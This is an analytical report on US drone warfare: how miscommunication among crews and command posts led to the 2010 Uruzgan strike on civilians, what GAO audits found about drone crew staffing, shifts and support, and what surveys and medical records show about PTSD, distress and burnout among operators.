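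Three vehicles were carrying villagers through the mountains. The passengers included students, shopkeepers, men hoping to find work in Iran and people with medical appointments. Most were Hazaras, a minority whom the Taliban had persecuted. Some kilometres away, American special forces and Afghan troops were preparing to search the village of Khod. Their helicopters had lifted off at 02:45, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020). The crew of an AC-130 gunship protecting the troops saw the vehicles flash their headlights and drive on together, and suspected Taliban reinforcements. The gunship left at 05:34 because it was short of fuel, and a Predator kept watch.

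About three hours later, two US Army helicopters fired on the vehicles. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reported up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Village elders also counted 23 dead, including two boys aged three and four.

The people who took part had very different views of the convoy and very different powers over the strike.

| Who and where | What they had to go on | What they could do |
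|---|---|---|
| Predator crew, Nevada | Live video, typed messages from Florida, radio contact with Khod | Warn the ground team, but not forbid a helicopter attack |
| Screeners (video analysts), Florida | The same video and digital maps | Send typed messages to Nevada and Kandahar, but not to Khod |
| Ground commander and his air controller, Khod | Radio reports from the Predator's pilot, intercepted Taliban radio traffic, advice from Afghan troops | Order the strike or hold it back |
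| Special forces operations centre, Kandahar | Video, maps, typed messages and, from about 08:00, a lawyer | Overrule the ground commander, if they could reach him in time |
| Colonel at Bagram, in command above Kandahar | The same video | Give Kandahar orders |
| Helicopter crews | A briefing by radio and their own eyesight | Hold their fire |

### How children became teenagers

At 05:36 the screeners in Florida typed that at least one child was near one of the vehicles. In Nevada, the sensor operator swore and said he doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not a rifle. Two minutes later the screeners reported two children. The pilot passed this on to the air controller at Khod as "two possible children", together with a possible rifle.

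An intelligence sergeant later read the screeners' messages aloud to the investigators, and none of the early ones contained the word "possible". Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* cautions that he may not have read them word for word. The sergeant maintained that every sighting before the attack had been only a possibility.

About two hours after the first report, the screeners counted 21 "military-aged males", no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers. The sensor operator guessed, without asking the screeners in Florida, that they were about twelve, and the pilot told the controller "early teens". The screeners then agreed and reduced the count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a boy of twelve or thirteen with a weapon was just as dangerous.

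Each change was small, and the screeners accepted the last one. They also missed the women in the vehicles. The video was too poor for anyone to be sure, so the crew was not simply suppressing an accurate report. But the crew resolved its doubts in favour of a threat. One investigator marked 13 passages in which it had changed the screeners' assessments in that direction, and 19 that suggested it wanted to confirm a good target. The pilot said early on that he hoped they would get to shoot the truck. McHale called the crew "almost juvenile in their desire to engage the targets".

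The crew's squadron commander objected that this was private talk on the intercom, which the pilot had kept out of his radio reports. He added that the controller at Khod had been leaning towards a strike from the start. Gregory sees merit in both views. In his reading, the gunship's crew and the troops at Khod had already begun to believe the vehicles were a threat, and the Predator crew then strengthened that belief.

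The squadron commander was right about the controller, but his defence of the pilot is less convincing. At 05:41 the crew thought they saw a scuffle in the back of the pickup. The pilot radioed his suspicions to the ground team at Khod without consulting the screeners. He said the men might be using human shields, which implied that the men were Taliban.

### A warning that stopped in Nevada

Shortly before 07:00, two F-15 jets flew over the convoy. The ground commander, who had asked for helicopters, was furious because he thought the noise had alerted the passengers. The vehicles turned west, away from Khod. They could have been leaving or flanking, which means circling round to attack from the side.

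At 07:10 the senior screener in Florida typed that the vehicles seemed to be evading the area, then added more urgently that they were too far from the troops to be flanking them. The mission intelligence coordinator in Nevada answered that it was too soon to tell, and then that the jets had spooked them. The screener did not know that the pilot never passed her assessment to Khod, and the first missile astonished her team.

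The pilot told investigators that he had made "the most conservative call", by which he meant assuming the worst about the vehicles to protect the troops. One of McHale's officers, a former brigade commander, took "conservative" to mean not firing. The Air Force's own inquiry defended the pilot by saying that his job was to report the convoy's position and direction, and the ground commander's job was to interpret them. This defence is less persuasive because the pilot had not limited himself to such reports that morning and had mentioned human shields.

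The ground commander could have stopped the strike, but he did not have the screener's opinion. Taliban radio traffic indicated that fighters were gathering, and he had reports from his outposts that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of imminent fighting. He concluded that the convoy was helping to encircle him.

He also thought it could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. An officer at Kandahar estimated 35 to 45 minutes, and one of the helicopter pilots about three hours. The case for self-defence depended on whether the threat was "imminent", but McHale found that people involved in the strike defined "imminent", "hostile intent" and "positive identification" differently.

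### Advice that did not reach Khod

At Kandahar, the video played on a large screen in front of people who could have intervened. For most of the night, the officer in charge was a captain three weeks into the post. His commander called him "barely adequate". His three senior officers were asleep, and he saw no reason to wake them. The unit's log has no entries for about two hours after 05:36.

A more experienced captain took over at 07:35. He saw that the vehicles were moving away and fetched the unit's lawyer, Brad Cowan. Cowan asked how far the convoy was from the troops, which was 12.8 kilometres. He then advised the unit's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Petit, that he saw no hostile act or hostile intent. He gave weight to the reports of children and the absence of heavy weapons, and suggested a show of force instead of a strike.

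At 08:20 Petit's superior, Colonel Gus Benton, had telephoned from Bagram and urged an attack because he believed the convoy was closing in on Khod. Benton later admitted that he had not looked at a map and had missed the symbol on the video that showed the convoy's direction. Despite Benton's urging, Petit agreed to a plan for helicopters to stop the vehicles so that soldiers could search them and question the passengers.

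For a short time, then, Petit had the authority to prevent the attack and good reasons to do so. But the ground commander knew nothing of the lawyer's advice or the new plan. To reach him, Kandahar had to send a typed message to Nevada, the Predator's pilot had to pass it on by radio, and the commander had to switch on his satellite phone. The commander testified that he had reported to Kandahar between 08:20 and 08:30 that he was about to approve a strike. Investigators could not confirm this because their copies of his reports stopped at 06:50. The day captain insisted that his unit would have stopped the attack if it had known. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the plan to search the vehicles supports his claim.

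The helicopter crews had been misinformed before they took off. The ground commander had requested aircraft by declaring an "AirTIC", an informal special forces term for troops who expected to need air support. As the request was passed on, this became "TIC", troops in contact, the emergency call for soldiers already in a fight. The sociologist Scott Snook, whom Elish cites, describes a similar process as "practical drift", in which a shortcut that works locally gradually departs from the written procedure that others still follow. He developed the idea while studying how American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994.

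One of the helicopter pilots believed a twelve-man American team was about to be overrun. The crews also heard of heavy weapons in the convoy, although nobody had identified any, and they could not see the Predator's video. The ground commander cleared them to attack at 08:43. According to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children. They could have held their fire from the start, but they saw the clothing only after they had hit the vehicles.

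### Who was held to account

McHale named four causes: ineffective command posts, the actions of the Predator crew, the decision to attack and poorly defined terms. He recommended reprimands or admonishments for three Army commanders and three staff officers. Elish reports that four officers received letters of reprimand, which damage a military career.

As an Army investigator, McHale could criticise the Predator crew but could not recommend punishing them. He could only ask the Air Force to investigate, and its inquiry concluded that the pilot had acted responsibly. The senior screener worked for a private contractor, so she was not subject to military discipline. This mattered less in her case because she had given the warning, but a contractor who had made a fatal mistake would also have been exempt.

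Public blame fell heavily on the crew. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* quoted the finding that drone operators had "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians. In a statement, the US Air Force (2010) attributed the failings to both ground and air units. This account served the Air Force's interests but was also closer to the full record. The crew in Nevada did not order the attack, fire the missiles or leave an inexperienced captain in charge at Kandahar. Elish elsewhere uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

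Elish also criticises McHale for treating the crew's conduct as a lack of professionalism, which implies that the killing would have been justified if everyone had followed the rules. She argues that prejudice shaped what the crew saw. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, as many Muslims do, the sensor operator took it as a sign of the Taliban. The pilot assumed that men whose weapons he could not see were hiding them under their clothes. Checklists may not correct such prejudice, but procedure did offer some protection, because the lawyer who asked for the distance and applied the rules advised against a strike.

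### One strike among many

The Uruzgan strike is well documented because it killed civilians. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded foreign forces in Afghanistan and had recently tightened the rules on air attacks, ordered an investigation within hours of learning of the deaths. A case in which a screener's doubt reached the ground commander in time would probably not have been investigated in this way. The record therefore shows how warnings can get lost, but not how often they do.

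The witnesses knew that their careers were at stake, and the ground commander brought a defence lawyer to his second interview. Censors removed parts of the file. Gregory adds that most critics have relied on the crew's transcript, which the *Los Angeles Times* published in 2011, and have therefore overstated the crew's role.

Crewed aircraft have been involved in similar disasters. In September 2009, a German commander in the Afghan province of Kunduz ordered American F-15 pilots to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The pilots saw crowds around the tankers and proposed a show of force to scatter them. The commander overruled them by declaring troops in contact, although he had no soldiers near the tankers and his base was ten kilometres away. Estimates of civilian deaths range from 60 to more than 140. The pilots' doubts had reached the man with the power to stop the attack,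 so better communication would not have been enough to prevent it.

Gregory also cites a study of incidents in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, which found that drone strikes were ten times more likely than strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. Such a comparison covers far more strikes than a single investigation, but it cannot show whether the division of work caused the difference.

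Both the fieldwork and the Uruzgan file concern the American military, and Elish's research excluded the CIA's drone programme. Armed forces with smaller crews or fewer layers of command may make different mistakes. Outsiders are unlikely to obtain another file like McHale's soon because, according to Geographical Imaginations, the US government has since severely restricted the release of information about drone strikes.

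## What audits show about staffing, hours and support

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, documented a shortage of drone crews that lasted through most of the 2010s. Its auditors counted posts and bonuses, compared promotion rates and asked crews about their hours.

The shortage of drone pilots began with rising demand for patrols. The US Air Force kept up 15 combat air patrols in fiscal 2007, according to GAO's *Air Force* (2014), and the defence secretary required 65 for fiscal 2013. The number of drone pilots grew from about 400 in 2008 to about 1,350 in 2013, largely because the Air Force borrowed pilots from crewed aircraft and then extended their tours indefinitely. Headquarters sometimes refused commanders' requests for more patrols because the additions would leave too few pilots for each patrol. The Joint Staff, which settles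 such disputes, overrode some of these refusals.

### Too few crews

A 2008 Air Force study set the standard at ten pilots per patrol. The study left out some work, including launches, landings and flight-safety evaluations, and headquarters officials told GAO that ten was probably too low. Units had between 7 and 8.5 pilots per patrol, and at times only 6.

Keeping one pilot at the controls day and night for a year takes 8,760 flying hours. Ten pilots would each fly about 876 hours, and seven about 1,250, not counting briefings and paperwork. *Stress and Dissatisfaction in the Air Force's Remotely Piloted Aircraft Community* (Hardison, Aharoni and colleagues, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, cites an Air Force figure of more than 900 flying hours a year for Predator and Reaper pilots, against 250 for fighter pilots. The comparison exaggerates the difference in total working time, since fighter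 pilots spend much longer preparing for each hour in the air.

GAO's audits and later follow-up give these staffing levels:

| Date | Group | People in post | Posts | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Pilots, all large drones | 1,366 | 1,600 | 85% |
| August 2015 | Pilots, Predator and Reaper | 908 | 1,168 | 78% |
| September 2019 | Pilots, Predator and Reaper | 1,320 | 1,652 | 80% |
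| September 2019 | Sensor operators, Predator and Reaper | 919 | 1,277 | 72% |
| May 2024 | Drone pilots | not given | not given | 115% |

Between 2015 and 2019 the Air Force gained more than 400 Predator and Reaper pilots, but the gap between pilots and posts hardly narrowed because it also kept adding posts. According to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), many of these were for a new wing that would let crews take turns away from combat. The 2019 shortfall was therefore partly the result of a plan to give crews more time away from combat. The gap for sensor operators grew from below 10 per cent in fiscal 2016 to 28 per cent in fiscal 2019.

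### Nights, commutes and sleep

For its 2020 audit, GAO held 14 focus groups with 105 pilots and sensor operators at three bases. Unit leaders recruited participants from those who were available, so the results can show what problems crews face but not how common they are.

Crews moved to a different shift every five to eight weeks. The health specialists at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada recommended three to four months on the same shift, to give the body clock time to adjust. But a longer stretch of nights also keeps crews out of step with their families for longer. Crews on the midnight shift had to decide every weekend whether to keep sleeping by day or get up with their children. One participant said, "I destroy my circadian rhythm to spend time with my kids."

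At Creech, the commute made the day even longer. The base had no permanent housing, and junior airmen without families lived at Nellis Air Force Base, about 50 miles away. The trip took 63 minutes each way by car or 105 by shuttle. After a twelve-hour shift, an airman who took the shuttle both ways had eight and a half hours left for everything else, including sleep.

Air Force rules forbid crews to fly without enough rest, but the rules rely on crews to report their own rest, and health officials at one base told GAO that crews often misreport it. Members of one focus group agreed, saying they did not want to be taken off the schedule and leave their colleagues with the extra work.

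### How a shortage feeds itself

A training official at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, where most active-duty Reaper crews learn to fly the aircraft, described a cycle to GAO. When experienced people leave the squadrons, fewer remain to fly missions or go to Holloman as instructors. The instructors already there take on more work, their morale suffers, and some leave too. The school then produces fewer new crews, so the squadrons stay short-staffed.

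GAO found that in September 2019 Holloman had 110 of its 147 authorised pilot instructors and 82 of its 141 authorised sensor operator instructors. Even the authorised numbers were too low, because the Air Force had calculated them for a course of 49 training days that had since grown to 83. Contractors gave 53 per cent of the instruction, serving personnel gave 27 per cent, and the remaining 20 per cent was not given at all. Of 25 incoming instructors, 17 had never been instructors or evaluators in a squadron and needed extra training. In June 2019 the responsible commander suspended about 15 per cent of the course, which eased the load on instructors but sent less fully trained people to the squadrons.

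Crews also missed training after they qualified. In 2014, pilots in all ten of GAO's focus groups reported limited opportunities for professional development, and one unit commander said the troops his pilots supported had pointed out that the pilots needed training. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017) also found a training shortfall in the Army, where 61 of 73 drone units flew less than half the required minimum of 340 training hours in fiscal 2015.

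The evidence that long hours make people leave is weaker, because it comes mainly from officials and from crews' own accounts. Those accounts are consistent with one another, but people who complain of overwork may stay for years if the pay and pension are good enough.

### Pay, promotion and reasons for leaving

Senior leaders at one base told GAO that people who wanted a rest from constant combat operations could get one only by leaving the service or moving to the Air National Guard. In exit interviews, people asked for more deployments, exercises and other chances to develop their careers. Some wanted to leave remote bases where their spouses could not find work. *Building a Healthy MQ-1/9 RPA Pilot Community* (Terry, Hardison and colleagues, 2018) attributes a large share of the sources of stress and dissatisfaction to career planning, which the Air Force controls.

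Hardison and colleagues held 28 focus groups with 186 airmen, who found their missions important and valued their coworkers. Some were also glad to live near their families. About a third of the airmen showed signs of burnout.

The Air Force offered pilots up to $35,000 a year to extend their service. In fiscal 2019, 75 per cent of eligible drone pilots who had previously flown crewed aircraft accepted, but only 53 per cent of those trained solely for drones did. This was a poor sign, because the Air Force was building its future workforce from the second group. But the acceptance rate is only a rough guide to how many pilots stay, because some stay without signing up for a fixed term.

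Private contractors competed with the Air Force for sensor operators, offering experienced ones more than $100,000 a year, according to an Air Force document cited by GAO. From late 2017 the Air Force introduced special duty pay and then re-enlistment bonuses. Among sensor operators at the end of their first enlistment, the share who re-enlisted rose from 42 per cent (35 of 84) in fiscal 2017 to 64 per cent (77 of 120) in the first part of fiscal 2019. Experienced operators in the focus groups nevertheless called the bonuses too small to affect their decision. The money may have mattered more to younger airmen, but the numbers are small and other conditions changed during the same years, so the rise does not prove that the bonuses worked.

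Drone pilots had also complained about promotion. In 2014 GAO criticised the Air Force for failing to analyse why their promotion rates were low. A 2019 audit found mixed results. According to Stars and Stripes' *Promotion rates improving for Air Force drone pilots, GAO says*, 94 per cent of eligible drone pilots were promoted from captain to major, the same as for fighter and bomber pilots. In 2016, though, only 20 per cent of those eligible became colonels, against 63 per cent of fighter pilots. GAO advised caution about the 20 per cent figure because so few drone pilots were eligible that one or two promotions could change it considerably.

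### What the Air Force changed

In 2015 the Air Force collected nearly 2,500 comments from drone units and drew up more than 140 initiatives in response. It also reduced the number of patrols, opened Reaper operations at another base, in South Carolina, and planned regular periods of "dwell", in which a unit would train and rest instead of flying combat missions.

In 2018 the Air Force told Congress that 57 per cent of the initiatives were complete. GAO found that "complete" could mean only that the responsible office had passed a task to someone else. The Air Force had marked the new wing as complete although it did not exist. Another initiative called for shifts to change every four to six months, but the squadrons GAO visited had kept their shorter rotations. In 2019 the Air Force closed the office that tracked the programme, with 17 initiatives still open.

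Crews also could not always use the support that psychologists and chaplains were meant to provide. Because missions are secret, the Air Force planned to give medical staff and chaplains security clearances and access to the buildings where crews work. At one base, medical officials and a chaplain told GAO that they still lacked the clearances. Creech had a Human Performance Team that included a psychologist, a physiologist and chaplains, but the team also served drone units in South Dakota, Missouri and South Carolina. A psychologist's post at the base's medical clinic had been vacant for nine months. In GAO's questionnaire, 66 of the 105 participants said the Air Force had never assessed their stress and fatigue from the job.

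Recruits may need such help earlier. In 10 of the 14 groups, participants said that some crew members had not understood at first that the work involved killing. One participant said he learned what he was getting into emotionally on the first day at Holloman, after qualifying as aircrew.

The pilot shortage ended, and the Air Force has filled more than 100 per cent of its drone pilot posts since 2022, according to GAO's follow-up notes to its 2017 audit. Air Force officials said in 2024 that they had enough people for the dwell policy because of high retention and reduced requirements, according to GAO's follow-up to its 2020 audit. The cycle therefore ended partly because the Air Force reduced its requirements. In April 2024, its special operations command began alternating six months in combat with a year out of it. Air Combat Command, which runs the squadrons at Creech, planned to alternate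 six months of each from October 2025.

Nobody has shown what this did for the crews' working lives. When GAO closed its recommendation on pilots' workload, the Air Force had supplied no evidence about workload. The Air Force pointed instead to the high share of drone pilots who accepted retention bonuses, which it treats as an indicator of quality of life. But pilots may accept a bonus of $35,000 a year and still get too little sleep. Surveys of sleep and working hours before and after the dwell policy would be much better evidence of its effect. The staffing figures also predate the 2026 war with Iran, and GAO's follow-up gives no comparable percentage for sensor operators.

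### Medals and veterans' benefits

The "R" device that replaced the cancelled Distinguished Warfare Medal dates from 2016, according to Army Times. The Air Force also completed some initiatives on recognition, creating a medal for people who operate or support drones, renaming Reaper squadrons from "Reconnaissance" to "Attack" and allowing crews to log combat time when their aircraft was in hostile airspace.

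Whether the military counts drone work as combat can also affect a person's medical care. Senators Jacky Rosen of Nevada and Kevin Cramer of North Dakota argued that drone crews' records did not show that they had taken part in combat, which could delay mental health care after they left the service. According to the Dayton Daily News' *Remote pilots operating drones in warfare would be eligible for combat-related benefits*, the Senate committee's version of the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation bill included their proposal for an official "combat identifier".

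It is unclear whether the identifier became law. Leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the final act from the House and Senate texts (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so a proposal in one chamber's bill could have been dropped. Army Times' account of the enacted law covers a study of drone crews' mental health but does not mention the identifier.

### The study that Congress ordered

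Section 737 of the act requires the study, according to Task & Purpose's *Congress wants to screen drone operators for PTSD, depression*. The Pentagon must establish how common PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout, moral injury and other mental health conditions are among drone operators and people who analyse combat imagery or assess targets. It must also examine shift work, disrupted sleep and exposure to civilian casualties, and judge whether the available support is adequate and accessible.

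DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* reports that the study will compare drone operators and analysts with crews of crewed aircraft and ground combat personnel. The bill's wording on the study closely follows an amendment that Nevada congressman Steven Horsford proposed in August 2025. Anthropologist Georgia Butcher told DefenseScoop that such research should have included analysts long ago, since they work with the same information as the crew and take part in the decisions. GAO's focus groups had included only pilots and sensor operators.

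President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). The Pentagon's unclassified report is due by 18 December 2026. An earlier request gives some reason to doubt that it will be on time. In July 2017 a Senate committee told the Air Force to report on the retention and mental health of drone pilots, and by February 2020 GAO had still not received a copy.

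Even if the report is published on time, it will come more than a decade after the Air Force began its reforms. To find out whether the reforms helped, the researchers would have to compare their results with older surveys that used the same questions. Molly Campbell of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that the study would look back at remote drone warfare after 2001. She thought it unlikely to cover the short-range drones used in Ukraine, because American forces have little experience fighting with them.

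## What surveys and medical records show about mental illness

Researchers estimate how many drone operators are mentally ill mainly by asking operators about their symptoms or by counting diagnoses in military medical records. Psychologists at the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine have surveyed Predator and Reaper crews several times since 2010, and epidemiologists have searched the records of Air Force pilots and Army drone operators. By either method, only a small minority of operators has PTSD, while distress, burnout and poor sleep are much more common.

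### The surveys of 2010 and 2012

In 2010 the Air Force researchers visited squadrons across the United States and handed out paper questionnaires, some at briefings before and after missions. They received 670 responses, a rate of 39 per cent. To measure distress, they asked crew members to rate from 0 to 4 how often each of 45 statements had applied to them in the past week. A total of 63 or more out of 180 counted as high distress, and Chappelle and colleagues report that about 20 per cent of crew members reached this level. On a separate PTSD checklist, 5 per cent scored in the high-risk range, compared with 2 per cent of non-combatant airmen at the same installation.

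Drone commanders wondered whether temporary circumstances had influenced these results, according to *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, one of two papers on the survey that followed. Air Force leaders asked for an online version, which cost less to run and could be completed at crews' workstations. In 2012 about 1,090 people in 17 squadrons took part, a response rate of 49 per cent. This time 10.72 per cent had high distress and 1.57 per cent had a high PTSD score.

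Chappelle and colleagues suggest that the Air Force's measures may partly explain the improvement. After 2010 it placed psychologists with top secret clearances in active-duty units, and some units made their rosters more predictable. GAO auditors later found a base where medical staff still lacked such clearances.

Respondents to the second survey had also spent less time at their station. In 2010, 64 per cent had been there for more than two years, compared with 42 per cent in 2012. Long-serving crew members in the second survey were about twice as likely as others to report high distress. If the same was true in 2010, the change in the sample would by itself have lowered the rate from 20 to about 17 per cent, and most of the decline would need another explanation. Working conditions may have improved, but people may also answer differently on a work computer than on an anonymous sheet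 of paper.

### Two PTSD rates from one questionnaire

The 2012 survey produced two figures for PTSD, 1.57 and 4.34 per cent, from the same answers to the same checklist. Respondents rated how much each of 17 symptoms had bothered them in the past month, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), so possible totals range from 17 to 85.

The lower figure, 1.57 per cent, counts the 17 of 1,084 respondents whose total score was 50 or more. Researchers often prefer this threshold for estimating how common PTSD is in a population because it identifies at least 90 per cent of people with a diagnosis and produces few false alarms.

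The higher figure, 4.34 per cent (47 people), is the share who fit the diagnostic manual's pattern, regardless of their total score. The pattern requires at least six symptoms rated 3 or more, spread across the manual's three groups. Someone could fit it with a total of only 29, by rating six symptoms at 3 and the other eleven at 1, but the lowest total among the 47 was 37.

| Total score | Did not fit the pattern | Fitted the pattern |
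|---|---|---|
| 17–36 | 998 | 0 |
| 37–49 | 39 | 30 |
| 50–85 | 0 | 17 |

Thirty people with moderate scores thus account for the gap between the two rates. Some probably had PTSD, while others may only have been exhausted. A tired shift worker with no trauma could report five of the six necessary symptoms: trouble sleeping, irritability, loss of interest, emotional numbness and feeling cut off from others. Only the sixth, a reliving symptom, has to concern a stressful military experience. About a third of the operators reported trouble sleeping, but fewer than a tenth had repeated disturbing memories of such an experience.

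Neither figure is a rate of diagnosis, because no clinician interviewed the respondents and the survey did not ask which traumatic events they had been through. A quarter of them had been to war in another job, often as aircrew, before they joined a drone unit, so some of their symptoms may date from that time.

The survey's figure of 4.3 per cent for drone crews is slightly above the 3.5 per cent of American adults who have PTSD in any one year, although the survey counts a pattern of symptoms and the national figure counts people who meet the full definition of the disorder. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues report that annual figure, but also point out that 4.3 per cent is well below the 8.7 per cent of Americans who can expect to have PTSD at some time in their lives. The lifetime comparison is less useful because a questionnaire about the past month will find fewer cases than a lifetime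 estimate.

### What crews blamed for their stress

Both surveys asked crews to name their main sources of stress. In 2010 they complained most about long hours and low manning, rotating shifts, moving daily between war and family, badly designed control stations, and staying alert to so much sound and video. In 2012 the leading complaints were low manning, extra duties and paperwork, rotating shifts and long hours. Crews described cancelled leave, six-day weeks and four twelve-hour shifts in a row. Nobody listed combat or the use of weapons as a top source of stress.

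These answers agree with what GAO's focus groups said about rosters and sleep, and they show what crews most wanted their commanders to fix. They are weaker evidence that killing does not trouble operators, because people asked about problems at work are likely to complain about the roster. Chappelle and colleagues warn that weapons and live video of combat may be very stressful for some people.

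In 2012, 39 per cent of respondents worked more than 50 hours a week. They were about twice as likely as the rest to report high distress, as were people on evening or night shifts. For a high PTSD score the ratio was about four, but that estimate is based on only 17 people, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 11.

The result for the PTSD symptom pattern is also uncertain. In the researchers' final statistical model, working more than 50 hours a week multiplied the risk by 2.36, with a plausible range from 1.01 to 5.17. A fuller model that also accounted for rank, age, shift and other characteristics reduced the ratio to 1.65, which could have been due to chance. All the estimates point towards a higher risk with longer hours, but do not establish how much higher.

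They also do not explain why. Longer weeks leave operators less time for sleep and family and expose them to more of the war. A full-time operator spends 30 to 50 hours a week watching live military operations. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare people who work equally long hours but see different amounts of violence.

### The people who did not answer

Slightly more than half of the crews did not take part in the 2012 survey, and nobody knows how ill they were. It is possible, however, to calculate how much they could change the result. Suppose non-respondents fitted the PTSD pattern *k* times as often as respondents. The rate for all crews would then be

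0.49 × 4.34% + 0.51 × *k* × 4.34%.

The true rate is about 2.1 per cent if none of the non-respondents was ill, 4.34 per cent if they were ill as often as the respondents, and about 6.5 per cent if they were ill twice as often. Under the same assumptions, the rate of high distress ranges from 5 to 16 per cent.

The direction of the error is unclear, because people with symptoms may be keen to report them or may avoid a questionnaire sent by their commander. Some sick operators very probably did not take part, so 2.1 per cent is best read as a lower limit. The published margin of error, from 3.3 to 5.7 per cent, allows only for chance, and non-response produces a wider range.

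The response rate also varied by command, at 57 per cent in Air Combat Command, 47 per cent in the Air National Guard and 27 per cent in special operations. These rates imply that special operations crews made up about 23 per cent of the force but 13 per cent of the respondents. Even if they fitted the PTSD pattern twice as often as other crews, weighting them by their share of the force would raise the overall rate only from 4.3 to 4.7 per cent. A bigger problem is that the survey contains little information about these crews themselves, since 140 of them answered and roughly 380 did not.

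### Burnout among crews and analysts

Burnout is far more common than PTSD in these surveys, though its rate depends heavily on the definition. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues summarise a survey of 296 Predator and Reaper operators in which 14 to 26 per cent had high levels of exhaustion and 7 to 17 per cent had high levels of cynicism. "High" meant feeling this way at least one day a week on average. WRVO's *High Levels Of 'Burnout' In U.S. Drone Pilots* (2011) reported a Pentagon study that found burnout in almost 30 per cent of the drone pilots surveyed.

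A stricter definition of burnout requires high exhaustion, high cynicism and a low sense of achievement together. *Sources and Levels of Stress among 70th Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Wing* (Prince, Chappelle and colleagues, 2015) uses this definition in a survey of Air Force intelligence staff. Fewer people will meet all three conditions than any one of them, so a figure for exhaustion alone overstates burnout under this definition.

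Prince and colleagues surveyed 1,822 people, 39 per cent of the wing, which intercepts and analyses communications. Its members do not fire weapons and rarely see images of combat, but 15.57 per cent of its intelligence operators were highly exhausted, compared with 10.40 per cent of support staff such as administrators and technicians. The operators were 1.62 times as likely as support staff to be highly distressed. Both groups reported the same five main sources of stress, including poor communication within units, disorganised management and too much work.

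The wing nevertheless had less burnout and distress than other Air Force intelligence units, including a wing whose analysts study imagery in direct support of troops. Seeing combat may explain the difference, but the two wings also have different missions and chains of command.

*Psychological and Spiritual Factors Affecting Well-Being Among Military Personnel* (Bufford and colleagues, 2022) sorted members of drone crews into a healthy group and a highly distressed group, which made up about a quarter of them. The distressed group contained more imagery analysts and more pilots who carried out strikes, but fewer sensor operators. The strongest predictors of distress were a lack of meaning and a feeling of being overextended at work.

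Sensor operators, who both watch and kill, were underrepresented among the distressed, while imagery analysts, who only watch, were overrepresented. This fits poorly with the idea, implied by Asaro's account, that people who do both suffer most. Watching alone therefore seems able to cause distress, or at least to accompany it. But sensor operators may differ from analysts in age, working hours or how the Air Force selects them, and any of these could account for part of the pattern.

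### Israeli operators and clinical interviews

Almost all of this research concerns Americans. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) is an exception. It reports on 41 Israeli drone operators who answered questionnaires at one air base in 2014. Most had wartime experience. Nine (22 per cent) had mild depression, and eleven scored above the threshold for anxiety. The researchers found no clinical PTSD.

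The sample is too small to show that PTSD is rarer in Israel. Only 28 people completed the most detailed PTSD questionnaire, and even if none of them had PTSD, the true rate in the group they came from could still be as high as 10 per cent. Participants were volunteers from a small community and may have worried that colleagues would recognise their answers.

Operators with more than three years in the job had depression scores about twice as high as newer ones (5.69 against 2.58), although both averages were within the normal range. Gal and colleagues think the difference may reflect burnout over a career more than exposure to combat, because pressure in the Israeli service increases with seniority. Combat experience made no statistically significant difference to depression, but only nine operators had no combat experience, so the study could have detected only a large effect.

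Questionnaires of this kind cannot replace a clinical interview, in which a psychologist asks about each symptom and the event behind it. Wood and colleagues interviewed American crews this way for *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators*, which they believed was the first study of how common PTSD is among drone operators to use clinical interviews. According to Gal and colleagues, Wood's team identified no current case of PTSD caused by remote warfare. The team did find raised levels of distress, depression and anxiety, but the people affected did not regard remote warfare as an important cause.

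These interviews support the view that checklists overstate PTSD among drone crews, but they do not rule out that remote work sometimes causes it. In *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues describe two American veterans in whom the same type of interview confirmed PTSD from drone work. Both had left the service, whereas Wood and colleagues studied serving operators, and people with severe symptoms may be less likely to stay in a squadron.

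### Air Force pilots in the medical records

Medical records don't have the low response rates of surveys because they cover everyone in the service. Psychiatric News' *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes no Matter What Type of Aircraft* (2013) describes a study by the epidemiologist Jean Otto and the Air Force doctor Bryant Webber. They compared 12 mental health outcomes in all 709 drone pilots and all 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who served in the US Air Force from 2003 to 2011.

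Drone pilots had about 60 per cent more mental health problems than jet pilots before any adjustment, according to UAS Vision's *UAS Pilots Have Same Mental Health Rates as Jet Pilots*. After Otto and Webber adjusted for age, time in service, number of deployments and earlier mental health problems, the two groups showed no significant difference in diagnoses of PTSD, depression or anxiety.

The adjustment is sensible, because many early drone pilots came from crewed aircraft and brought their medical histories with them. But it may remove part of the effect of drone work. If a pilot became depressed in his first year on Predators and again in his third, the method could count the first illness as one he had before he started. Deployments are also hard to compare, since a drone pilot can fight a war for years without leaving Nevada.

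PTSD was too rare for a precise comparison. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues cite Otto and Webber for a rate below 1 per cent, which among 709 pilots means seven cases at most. With so few cases, the study could have missed a doubling of the risk. It also covered only pilots, not sensor operators or intelligence coordinators.

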